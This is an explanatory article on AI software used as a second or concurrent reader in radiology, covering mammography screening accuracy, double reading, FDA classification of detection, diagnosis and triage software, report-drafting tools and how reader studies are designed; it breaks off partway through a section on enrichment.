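# AI as a Second Reader in Radiology: Device Regulation, Evidence and Liability

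## What a second reading is and how its value is measured

In radiology, a second reading is another interpretation of a medical image, intended to catch what one reader alone would miss. Most European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Software was first used as an assistant. ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998, marked suspicious places on a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect after reading the image without the software's help. Newer programs can show their findings from the start or count as one of the two readers. Since September 2026, one company has held a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

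How much a second reading helps depends equally on how often the first reader errs and whether the second reader errs on the same images.

### Why radiologists miss findings

Radiologists miss some abnormalities because they overlook them and others because they judge them harmless. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, estimated that for every 80 cancers American mammography screening found, another 20 went undetected until later. About half of those 20 had cancerous features that readers overlooked, and the rest had features that looked benign.

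*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews an eye-tracking study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody in which clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the clinician looked at it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or came back to it, but still did not report it.

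*Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives a different split, attributing 60–80% of errors to perception and only 20–40% to misinterpretation. The two counts probably measure slightly different things. A later reviewer cannot tell from a written report whether the radiologist stared at a spot for several seconds and dismissed it, and so may well class that miss as a failure to see.

Readers can also miss things they look at directly. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched for nodules in stacks of chest CT images (cross-sections through the body), with a picture of a gorilla inserted into the last case. Twenty of them failed to notice the gorilla, although they looked at it for about a third of a second on average. Finding one abnormality also makes a reader less likely to report another in the same image, an effect called satisfaction of search.

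A mark on the image should help the radiologist catch a finding they overlooked, but it should help less with one they have already examined and dismissed. In that case, a rating of how suspicious the finding is, or a colleague's opinion, is more useful.

### Double reading and single reading

In double reading, two radiologists read each examination, though English programmes also use specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians as readers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading for organised screening, a conditional recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

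Programmes differ in what they do when the two readers disagree. The simplest rule is to recall the woman for further tests whenever either reader wants to. A screening region in the south of the Netherlands used this rule in 2013–2015. Most programmes instead send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader decides, or to a consensus meeting. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) drew on 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Norway's programme usually holds a consensus discussion even when both readers find the mammogram suspicious, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

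### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader or test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The recall rate is the percentage of all screened people whom the programme calls back. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled people who have the disease, and it falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if the reader's skill stays the same.

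*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in a Dutch region for about two years. The programme recalled 3,562 women, a recall rate of 3.6%, and 704 of them had cancer, a positive predictive value of 19.8%. Another 162 women had interval cancers, meaning they received a normal result and were then diagnosed with cancer before their next screening round. That is a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 examinations. Counting these cancers as misses gives a sensitivity of 704 out of 866, or 81%. Specificity works out at about 97%.

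Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of readers' mistakes, because many could not have been seen at screening. Reviewers who know where the cancer later appeared find it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Programmes that screen less often also leave more time for cancers to appear between screenings, which makes their sensitivity look worse.

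American radiologists recall far more women. *National performance benchmarks for modern screening digital mammography* reports a recall rate of 11.6%, a sensitivity of 86.9%, a specificity of 88.9% and a positive predictive value of 4.4%, so roughly 22 of every 23 recalls were false alarms. In later figures from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, 94.3% of US radiologists reading tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, met the recommended range for sensitivity, but only 71.5% met the one for recalls. Software that cuts false alarms can therefore help more in the United States than in a European programme that already recalls fewer than one woman in 25.

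Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A reader who recalls women at the slightest doubt finds more cancers but also frightens more healthy women. Software typically gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an image counts as suspicious, which makes the trade-off explicit. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

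An AUC describes how well a program ranks images, but a clinic works at one cut-off, and the choice of cut-off changes the results without changing the AUC. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) tabulates a Danish simulation in which the same program replaced one of two radiologists at two cut-offs. At the lower cut-off, screening found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of the women. At the higher one, it found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%.

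### What a second reader adds

A reader with 75% sensitivity and 97% specificity who screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer, would find 60 cancers and falsely recall about 298 of the 9,920 healthy women. Suppose a second reader of the same accuracy is added and either reader can trigger a recall. If their errors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a cancer because the first missed it, the second would find 75% of the 20 cancers the first missed, bringing the total to 75. The second would also recall 3% of the healthy women the first had cleared, raising false recalls to about 586. If both readers made exactly the same errors, the second reading would add cost without changing who is recalled.

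| Arrangement | Cancers found (of 80) | False recalls | Recall rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 298 | 3.6% | 17% |
| Two readers, identical errors, either can recall | 60 | 298 | 3.6% | 17% |
| Two readers, independent errors, either can recall | 75 | 586 | 6.6% | 11% |
| Two readers, independent errors, a third settles disagreements | about 67 | 26 | 0.9% | 72% |

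When either reader can trigger recall, the gain in cancers is

$$\text{extra cancers} = M \times (1 - q)$$

where *M* is the number of cancers the first reader missed and *q* is the chance that the second reader misses one of those too. With *M* = 20, independence means *q* = 0.25 and 15 extra cancers, while identical errors mean *q* = 1 and none. The second reader's overall sensitivity does not appear in the formula. Someone who finds 64 of the 80 cancers, including all 60 that the first reader found, adds 4. Someone who finds only 48, but whose 48 include all 20 that the first reader missed, adds 20. A second opinion is worth more the less its misses overlap with the first reader's, and a less accurate reader can be the better partner.

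In practice, two readers often make the same errors. In the Dutch data of Coolen and colleagues, the first reader found 616 cancers and falsely recalled 2,312 women. The second reader, who could not see the first reader's decision, added 82 cancers and 530 false recalls. Counting interval cancers, the first reader had missed 250 cancers. A second reader with the same sensitivity and false-recall rate but independent errors would have caught about 178 of them and added about 2,260 false recalls. The actual second reader therefore added about half as many cancers and about a quarter as many false recalls as an independent one would have.

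Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because no reader can find a cancer that does not yet show on the image. Some may come from shared information, since both radiologists could see whether the mammographer who took the images would have recalled the woman. The extra cancers are also not all equally worth finding. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught, 59% were the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught, and a few of these low-grade tumours might never have caused harm.

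### What arbitration changes

In the example of 10,000 women, the two independent readers agree on recalling 45 women with cancer and about 9 without. They disagree about 607 others, 30 of whom have cancer. If a third reader with the same accuracy and independent errors decides those 607 cases, 22 or 23 of the 30 women with cancer are recalled, along with about 17 healthy women. This brings the total to 67 or 68 cancers found and about 26 false recalls. The third reader's decisions therefore lead to fewer cancers being found than under the either-reader rule, but more than a single reader finds, and they eliminate nearly all the false recalls.

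If either reader can trigger recall, a false alarm raised by only one of them leads to an unnecessary recall, but with arbitration the disagreement goes to a third reader, who can overrule the false alarm.

No real programme does as well as the table's last line, because arbiters get the hardest images and tend to miss many of the same things as their colleagues. But double reading with arbitration still recalled fewer women and detected more cancers than either reader alone would have in a study by Cooper and colleagues. The study covered 382,490 women in England whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The two readers wanted to recall 5.09% and 4.73% of the women, and the programme recalled 3.96% after arbitration. It detected 3,355 cancers, compared with the 3,066 that the first reader had flagged and the 3,226 that the second had.

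Those counts make arbitration look somewhat better than it is. Screening confirms a cancer only in women it recalls, so when arbiters wrongly dismiss a reader's suspicion, the mistake comes to light later, as an interval cancer or at the next round. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports a case from the film era in the Netherlands, where consensus double reading added 37 cancers but dismissed one that later surfaced as an interval cancer. Arbiters make many such decisions. At a single unit in Northern Ireland, Robinson and Johnston counted 815 disputed mammograms in two years (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, found 40 cancers and returned the other 503 to routine screening.

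Second reading works only if the second reader forms a separate opinion. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if not. Blinding made almost no difference when the first reader had not recalled her. Readers who could see a colleague's suspicion tended to defer to it, and such agreement can bypass arbitration. The comparison was observational, and centres that blind their readers may differ in other ways. The same problem could still arise when the other reader is an AI program.

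### The roles software can take

A mammogram may show a faint cluster of calcium specks, which can be an early sign of cancer. How the cluster is handled depends on the software's role.

With second-reader software, the radiologist first reads the mammogram unaided and reaches a decision. The software displays its marks only after that, and the radiologist goes back to each marked place, with a second chance to see any specks they overlooked. ImageChecker, which worked this way, is an example of computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks places on an image for the reader to inspect.

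In concurrent reading, the software's marks are available from the start. The radiologist may look at the marked specks first, which can save time, but never forms an opinion without the software's influence. Many current programs also rate how suspicious a finding is, which is called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gives a probability of malignancy goes beyond detection.

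Computer-aided triage (CADt) changes when the radiologist reads the mammogram. The software scores the specks as suspicious and moves the case up the queue, and a radiologist then interprets it as usual. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* reports that one such product, cmTriage, also lets a practice send suspicious cases to its most senior radiologists. Writers on screening use "triage" more loosely, for example to describe the Swedish MASAI trial, where the software's score decided whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram.

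Software used as an independent second reader replaces one of the two radiologists. The other radiologist and the software each read the mammogram, and this counts as a double reading. If the radiologist clears the woman but the software flags the mammogram, a human has to decide. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tests two versions of this. In one, the software's result stands whenever it agrees with the first radiologist's. In the more cautious version, it stands only when both results clear the woman. The remaining mammograms go to a second radiologist.

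The saving is smaller than one reading per woman because software and radiologists often disagree. In a simulation on 249,402 Danish mammograms, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* found that replacing the second reader with software raised the arbitration rate by 1.22 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 1.58 points. Dropping arbitration to save more labour risks more recalls. Sossavi and colleagues cite a German simulation in which either the software or a single radiologist could trigger recall. This arrangement found as many cancers as ordinary double reading, but the recall rate rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%.

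Autonomous reading removes the radiologist from some examinations. Under the Berlin company Vara's September 2026 certificate, software issues the report for mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest, according to MedTech Dive. If the software misses an abnormality and classifies the mammogram as clearly normal, the patient receives a normal result without a radiologist having read it.

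### Routes to market

A manufacturer needs a regulator's permission or a certificate before selling software for any of these roles, and the route depends on the risk and on whether a similar device already exists. In the United States, premarket approval (PMA) applies to the highest-risk devices (class III). The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the most stringent type of application, requiring scientific evidence from the manufacturer that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

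Most moderate-risk (class II) devices need only 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If a low- or moderate-risk device is new and has no equivalent, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification, which creates a category that manufacturers of later devices can cite. IDx-DR, software that checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them, received De Novo classification in April 2018.

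A device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. For higher-risk devices, the manufacturer obtains the mark after review by a notified body, a private certifier. The mark does not oblige anyone to use the device. National guidelines determine whether a screening programme may adopt autonomous reading, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

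## How US law defines software that assists a radiologist

R2 Technology applied for premarket approval of ImageChecker in December 1997, and the FDA granted it on 26 June 1998. The device scanned each mammogram film with a laser, and a computer searched the digitised image for possible signs of cancer. After reading the film unaided, the radiologist switched on monitors that showed the same images with suspicious areas marked. The FDA reported that radiologists detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, up from about 80 without it. These figures came from R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

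If the whole gain came from the roughly 10 in every 100 cancers that readers overlooked, the marks helped them find nearly eight of those 10, which is a lot to expect in ordinary practice.

### Reading order as part of the intended use

The FDA's approval record made this sequence part of ImageChecker's purpose, not just advice. The software was to draw attention to marked areas after the radiologist had finished the initial reading. The agency used the same wording, "after the initial reading has been completed", in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, a rival system it approved that January.

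The phrase matters because the FDA approves a device for an intended use, the purpose the manufacturer states in the labelling, and judges safety and effectiveness for that use. ImageChecker's approval covered only radiologists who had already read the film, so R2 could not sell the machine for use by radiologists who looked at the marks first.

Second Look's instructions set the same order. The radiologist first decided whether the woman needed further tests, then looked at a paper printout on which the software had drawn rectangles around clusters of calcium specks and ellipses around possible masses. If the printout had no marks, the radiologist had nothing more to do. The decision about further tests had to be based on the films and the clinical information, never on the printout.

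When radiologists read the films before seeing the printout, a mark could add a recall but a missing mark could not cancel one. In one of the manufacturer's studies, ten radiologists judged 3,946 screening mammograms, picking out 657 for further work-up before seeing the printouts and adding 20 afterwards. In another set of 930 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis, Second Look left 139 of the cancers unmarked. A radiologist who started from the printout and skimmed the rest of the film could have missed some of those. The FDA accepted that the software did not raise the risk of missed lesions, but only when it was "used as labeled".

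The label restricts what the manufacturer may claim. Clinicians may still use a device outside its labelled purpose, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. A radiologist who turned on the software's marks before reading the images unaided was therefore not breaking device law, but gave up the protection on which the FDA's safety judgement depended.

### The four types

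A type of device that was not sold before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however low its risk, until the FDA moves it to another class. ImageChecker started in class III. Between July 2017 and May 2018, the FDA used De Novo classification to place three newer types of software directly in class II. These three and detection software like ImageChecker are the four types that US regulations now define for finding, rating or prioritising abnormalities on images.

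QuantX, made by Quantitative Insights, was the first CADx product. The company applied in April 2017 and the FDA granted the request on 19 July, according to the agency's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Software for Lesions Suspicious for Cancer* (2020). QuantX calculates a score for a lesion on a breast MRI scan. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, describes QuantX's role as that of a second reader. The regulation for this type of software leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician.

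The first CADt device was ContaCT, Viz.ai software that alerts specialists to a possible stroke on a brain scan. The FDA granted ContaCT's De Novo request on 13 February 2018. Under the agency's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), CADt software may not mark a location on the original image or remove any case from the reading queue.

The combined type, often written CADe/x, both locates a finding and characterises it. Its first product was Imagen's OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025) added the type to the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2025, although the classification had applied since 24 May 2018. The delay caused some confusion, and Carey, in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*,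 reported that the agency was moving CADe and CADx out of class III, when it was adding a seven-year-old De Novo decision to the code.

| Type and regulation | What the software provides | What the human must still do | First device | How the type reached class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADx, 21 CFR 892.2060 | A rating or other description of a lesion | Make the diagnosis and decide on treatment | QuantX (breast MRI) | De Novo, 19 July 2017 |
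| CADe or "medical image analyzer", 892.2070 | Marks on places that may be abnormal | Review the image and judge what each mark means | ImageChecker (mammography) | Premarket approval in 1998, then reclassification in 2020 |
| CADt, 892.2080 | An alert or a higher place in the queue | Interpret every image, flagged or not | ContaCT (suspected stroke) | De Novo, 13 February 2018 |
| Combined detection and diagnosis, 892.2090 | The location of a finding and a description of it | Review the image and make the clinical judgement | OsteoDetect (wrist fractures) | De Novo, 24 May 2018 |

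The human in the table need not be a radiologist. OsteoDetect is also suitable for clinicians in primary care, emergency medicine and urgent care, according to AuntMinnie's *Imagen wins FDA nod for AI detection of wrist fracture*. An emergency doctor can therefore use it to help read a wrist X-ray before any radiologist has seen the image, but it does not replace the doctor's own reading.

How a manufacturer has to test its software depends on whether the software detects or diagnoses. A detection (CADe) program has to find abnormalities across a whole image. A diagnosis (CADx) program may start from a spot the radiologist has already picked out, and has to rate it correctly. A company could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

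The FDA relied on this difference in April 2026, when it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt some future products of all four types from 510(k) review. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes the agency's view that an earlier clearance does not prove a manufacturer competent to develop the next device. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) application under one detection or diagnosis product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had an authorised product.

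The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a program unsafe. The FDA disagreed, because a physician reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy. The objection is relevant to all four definitions, since each relies on a human to make the final judgement. A reviewer can reject a plainly wrong mark, such as one on a skin fold, but is much less likely to catch a plausible error.

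### The move from class III to class II

On 22 January 2020 the FDA published three orders in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules. Two of them codified the QuantX and ContaCT decisions. The other, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), moved CADe from class III to class II, effective 21 February. The change covered software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays.

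The FDA had explained its reasons in a proposal with the same title, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018). It had approved 11 of these devices since 1998 and believed it now understood their risks. Similar software for finding lung nodules and colon polyps on CT scans was already in class II, and no manufacturer had recalled any of it. The class III devices had been recalled three times, but only once in the previous ten years, when a product was distributed without approval. The agency had received one adverse event report about them, more than ten years earlier.

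That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also failed to mark, the hospital may see no device problem to report. One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of users and a quality assurance process for each device. The FDA declined, replying that it had not needed studies of clinical use in nearly 20 years of regulating the software, and that it could still order surveillance of a class II device under some conditions.

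Manufacturers of new CADe products now file a 510(k) instead of a premarket approval application. They must also meet special controls, including evidence that the software improves readers' performance. The lower class also makes it easier for injured patients to sue the manufacturer, because premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that 510(k) clearance does not.

Under the definition that came with the move, CADe software directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image and is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The definition does not cover triage or recommending a diagnosis, so a manufacturer that wants to sell the same algorithm for either purpose has to seek authorisation under another device type.

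### From second reader to concurrent reader

Under the 2020 definition, the order of reading depends on the individual product, and the manufacturer has to describe it in the labelling. ImageChecker's marks came after the initial reading, but a medical image analyzer under 892.2070 directs attention "during interpretation".

A commenter asked the FDA which products the new rule would cover and gave three examples. The FDA replied that concurrent software, which shows marks during the radiologist's normal review, probably counted as CADe, software that calculates a patient's risk of disease as CADx, and software that suggests an order for the worklist as CADt. Concurrent software and second-reader software could therefore belong to the same legal type.

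Later products have made use of this. In September 2023 the FDA cleared Overjet's program for finding signs of disease around the roots of teeth, under the same regulation as ImageChecker. Its intended use describes it as "concurrent read" detection software, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA device data. The FDA's product-code entry for fracture software of the combined type, which Innolitics also reproduces, describes the whole category as programs that provide a concurrent read for the presence or absence of a fracture.

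A radiologist who looks at the software's marks before finishing an unaided reading therefore departs from ImageChecker's original label, but a dentist who does the same with Overjet's program follows its label. In 2018 the FDA listed failure to follow the reading protocol among the health risks of CADe, because it could lower sensitivity.

Concurrent reading also needs a different argument for safety. Second Look's makers could argue that the software could only supplement a decision the radiologist had already made. With concurrent software, there is no earlier decision. If the radiologist decides that a faint shadow is harmless because the software did not mark it, the software has caused the radiologist to miss a finding they might have made alone. The manufacturer has to show that the gains outweigh such losses, so the evidence has to compare complete readings with and without the software.

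### A triage flag that a reader treats as a diagnosis

A radiologist who sees that triage software has moved a case to the top of the queue knows that the software found something suspicious, even though no mark appears on the image. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software rules out any output from the image analysis beyond triage and notification, but it cannot prevent the radiologist from drawing that conclusion. In its order on this type of device, the FDA listed the use of triage output for primary interpretation, or as an aid to diagnosis, as one of the risks.

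In April 2022, the FDA warned healthcare providers about software that flags brain scans for a blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke. Its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, followed reports from clinical use suggesting that some providers did not know what the products were for. The FDA reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that some products cover only certain arteries. A doctor who assumes an unflagged scan shows no blockage could delay treatment or miss the stroke.

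In a clearance summary from Innolitics, one mammography triage program had a sensitivity of 84.4% and would flag about 6.4% of examinations in a screening population. It would leave roughly 16 of every 100 cancers unflagged. That is tolerable for sorting a queue, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the women with those cancers would be in danger if the radiologist only glanced at the unflagged cases.

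The software remains CADt however the reader uses it, because its legal type depends on the manufacturer's intended use. A manufacturer that advertised the flag as a diagnosis would be offering a different device and need a new authorisation. If a doctor treats the flag as a diagnosis, the FDA can do little beyond using labelling and warnings and pressing manufacturers to inform their customers. In the 2022 letter, the FDA also acknowledged that performance in clinical practice may not match the data submitted before sale. In 2020, it had seen no need to require CADe manufacturers to routinely collect data on clinical performance.

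### A foundation model that marks findings

In September 2026 DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, which its developer describes as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. Such a model learns general patterns from a very large collection of images, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. The FDA still cleared the product as CADe. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it locates four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest and around the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung.

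The classification makes sense because the four types describe what software gives the reader, not how it was built. ImageChecker used much simpler methods on scanned film, but it also gave the radiologist places to inspect. However, a foundation model may be able to do far more than its label allows. DeepHealth plans to use the same model to develop further findings and workflow features. The clearance covers the four categories, and the manufacturer must take any other ability through review before it becomes an authorised use.

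A manufacturer can get the FDA's agreement to some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which specifies future modifications as part of the application. The FDA pointed companies to these plans when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. The plans suit planned updates to a detector better than a change in its role from marking nodules to writing the report.

### Software that drafts the report

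Report-drafting software fits the four types poorly. It analyses the whole image and writes much of the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. The FDA gave three such products breakthrough designation in 2026: Cognita's chest X-ray model in March, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's drafting software in November.

Breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, more flexible trial designs where appropriate and priority in review, but it is not clearance. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported that nearly 1,300 products had received the designation and that the agency does not usually explain its reasons, even to the companies. According to the company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of designated devices have gained marketing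 authorisation.

The designation can also be narrower than the product. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, wrote that First Read would produce preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. But Palmer reported that Aidoc's designation applies to the product's use in detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

Testing is the main regulatory difficulty. A developer of fracture-detection software can collect X-rays with and without fractures and measure how often the program is right. But a drafted report might mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every finding separately would be infeasible. False statements are also a greater concern, because a program that comments on everything has many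 more chances to be wrong. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, found that they were generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that they sometimes described things that were not there.

Harrison.ai's early results show why companies are pursuing the idea anyway. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time. In the company's internal tests on 14 important findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These figures don't measure how often radiologists accepted errors in the drafts. A radiologist given a draft checks a description instead of writing one, and may search the image less thoroughly if the draft reads fluently and describes the image as normal.

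Software that writes part of a report can also fall outside device regulation. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA gave the example of a program that proposes a summary with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings. The program may not count as a device if it meets all four legal conditions for decision-support software. Carey lists these conditions in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, and the first is that the software must not analyse medical images. A program that worked from the X-ray itself could therefore need authorisation when one that reached the same conclusion from the radiologist's findings did not.

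Companies may not sell image-based drafting tools in the United States until the FDA authorises them. Radiology practices already use some of them in research studies supervised by ethics boards. In June 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was planning to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. In Harrison.ai's design, a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

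### Reporting without a radiologist

By early December 2026, the FDA had not announced that it had authorised any radiology software to report images without a radiologist. Even if the agency cleared the drafting tools in their present form, a radiologist would still sign each report. According to RAPS, most of the detection and diagnosis software that the FDA has authorised supports a clinician's decision rather than serving as the primary diagnostic tool.

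The FDA already allows autonomous reading by IDx-DR, a retinal-image program that it classified in 2018. But a company that wanted to bring software like Vara's to American mammography could not rely on any of the four radiology types, because they all leave interpretation or the final decision to a human. It would have to seek De Novo classification or premarket approval.

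## What a manufacturer must prove before sale in the United States

Clinicians still read the images when they use detection software (CADe), so the FDA considers more than the software's own accuracy. The special controls in the FDA's 2020 order require the manufacturer to submit test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when clinicians follow its instructions. A program could find 95% of cancers by itself and still not meet this requirement if radiologists using it had already seen everything it marked, or if its false alarms distracted them.

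The manufacturer must also report the program's standalone performance, meaning its accuracy with no human involved. The test set must include enough cases from groups on which the program might perform differently, such as women with dense breasts or images from one make of machine. The label must describe the reading protocol, the training users need and situations in which the device may fail. The rule for combined detection and diagnosis software has nearly the same requirements, and adds that the readers in the test must resemble the intended users in training, certification and experience.

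Triage software serves a different purpose, so its manufacturer must show that it triages effectively, for example by getting urgent images to a reader sooner. According to Innolitics, the developers of MammoSightAI, which flags suspicious mammograms, tested it on 1,019 cases without comparing it with radiologists or asking any to read with it. They measured its processing time and its accuracy, which reached an AUC of 0.963 against a target of above 0.95. The test did not show whether radiologists find more cancers when they use the program, and the manufacturer may not claim that they do.

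Even detection software does not always need a new reader study. The rules allow standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable". In November 2024 the FDA cleared an updated version of Transpara, a concurrent reading aid for mammography, on standalone testing alone. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)* reports a test set of 10,207 examinations, 1,350 of them with cancer, and an AUC of 0.960 for ordinary digital mammograms and 0.955 for tomosynthesis. The manufacturer claimed equivalence to its own earlier version. Presumably, if radiologists read better with the old version and the new one is at least as accurate, they will read better with the new one too. That is plausible for a modest update but not guaranteed, because a second reader's value depends on catching what the first one misses, and an update could gain accuracy entirely on cancers that radiologists already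 find.

### How a reader study works

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers nonbinding recommendations for testing detection software. They formally exclude products that combine detection and diagnosis, though Innolitics has seen the FDA refer to the guidance for other device types. A recent study of one combined product, Therapixel's MammoScreen 3, which the FDA cleared in August 2024, used the same basic design that the guidance recommends.

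The manufacturer first collects cases, usually stored images of patients whose outcomes are already known. One accepted method is to take every consecutive case that meets criteria set in advance. No case may come from the images used to develop the software. The FDA lets manufacturers add cases with disease, a practice called enrichment, because testing in ordinary practice can require a very large number of patients. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer, a study needs about 16,700 women to include 100 cancers. Manufacturers may also add unusually difficult cases, such as small colon polyps, but the agency advises against choosing cases by how well the software handles them. Therapixel used 240 mammograms, each with an earlier one for comparison.

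Researchers then have to establish which patients had the disease, a determination called the reference standard. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but few healthy women have one, so researchers usually rely on later examinations to confirm that a case was normal. For MammoSightAI, a normal case needed at least 12 months of clear follow-up imaging. If experts set the reference standard by reviewing the images, they should not also serve as readers in the study. The researchers also decide in advance how close a reader's mark must be to the true location of the disease to count as correct.

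The order of reading depends on how clinicians will use the product:

- For second-reader software, the FDA describes a sequential design. The radiologist reads a case unaided and records a decision, then immediately sees the software's marks and may revise it.
- For concurrent reading, the agency describes a crossover design. In the first session, each radiologist reads half the cases with the software and half without. In the second session the halves swap.

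In a crossover study, a radiologist who remembers a case from the first session has an advantage in the second, so the FDA recommends a gap, or washout, of at least four weeks between sessions. Readers may also be sharper in the second session. Swapping the halves ensures that any such improvement helps the aided and unaided readings equally and cancels out when they are compared.

For each case, the radiologist typically makes a clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rates the level of suspicion on a finer scale. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give an ROC curve. The FDA prefers the main result to include a measure based on the curve, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Studies usually compare radiologists using the software with the same radiologists working unaided. For second-reader software, the agency also accepts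 a comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which would normally be harder to beat.

Manufacturers want to make a claim about radiologists and patients in general, not just the ones in the study. Both are therefore samples, and the statistics have to allow for luck in drawing each. The standard approach is a multi-reader multi-case study, ideally with every reader reading every case. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the measured improvement is

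$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{RC}$$

where *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. The first variance, σ²_R, measures how much the software's benefit differs between radiologists, σ²_C how much it differs between cases, and σ²_RC what is left over from particular pairings of reader and case. More cases do nothing to shrink the first term. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between radiologists, a study with four readers has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with a million images. With 23 readers, this part of the error falls to about 2 points.

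Therapixel recruited 23 radiologists. Innolitics reports that their average AUC rose from 0.797 without the software to 0.871 with it, and their average sensitivity from 70.6% to 79.3%. Specificity also rose by 2.1 points, so the radiologists did not find the extra cancers just by calling more images suspicious. Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* gives a confidence interval of 4.0 to 13.3 points for the gain in sensitivity. The study is good evidence that the software helped under these conditions, but the average benefit could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 more cancers found of every 100 cancers present.

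### Why a good result can mislead

Enrichment changes what a positive result means. The share of positive results that are correct depends on the proportion *p* of people who have the disease:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

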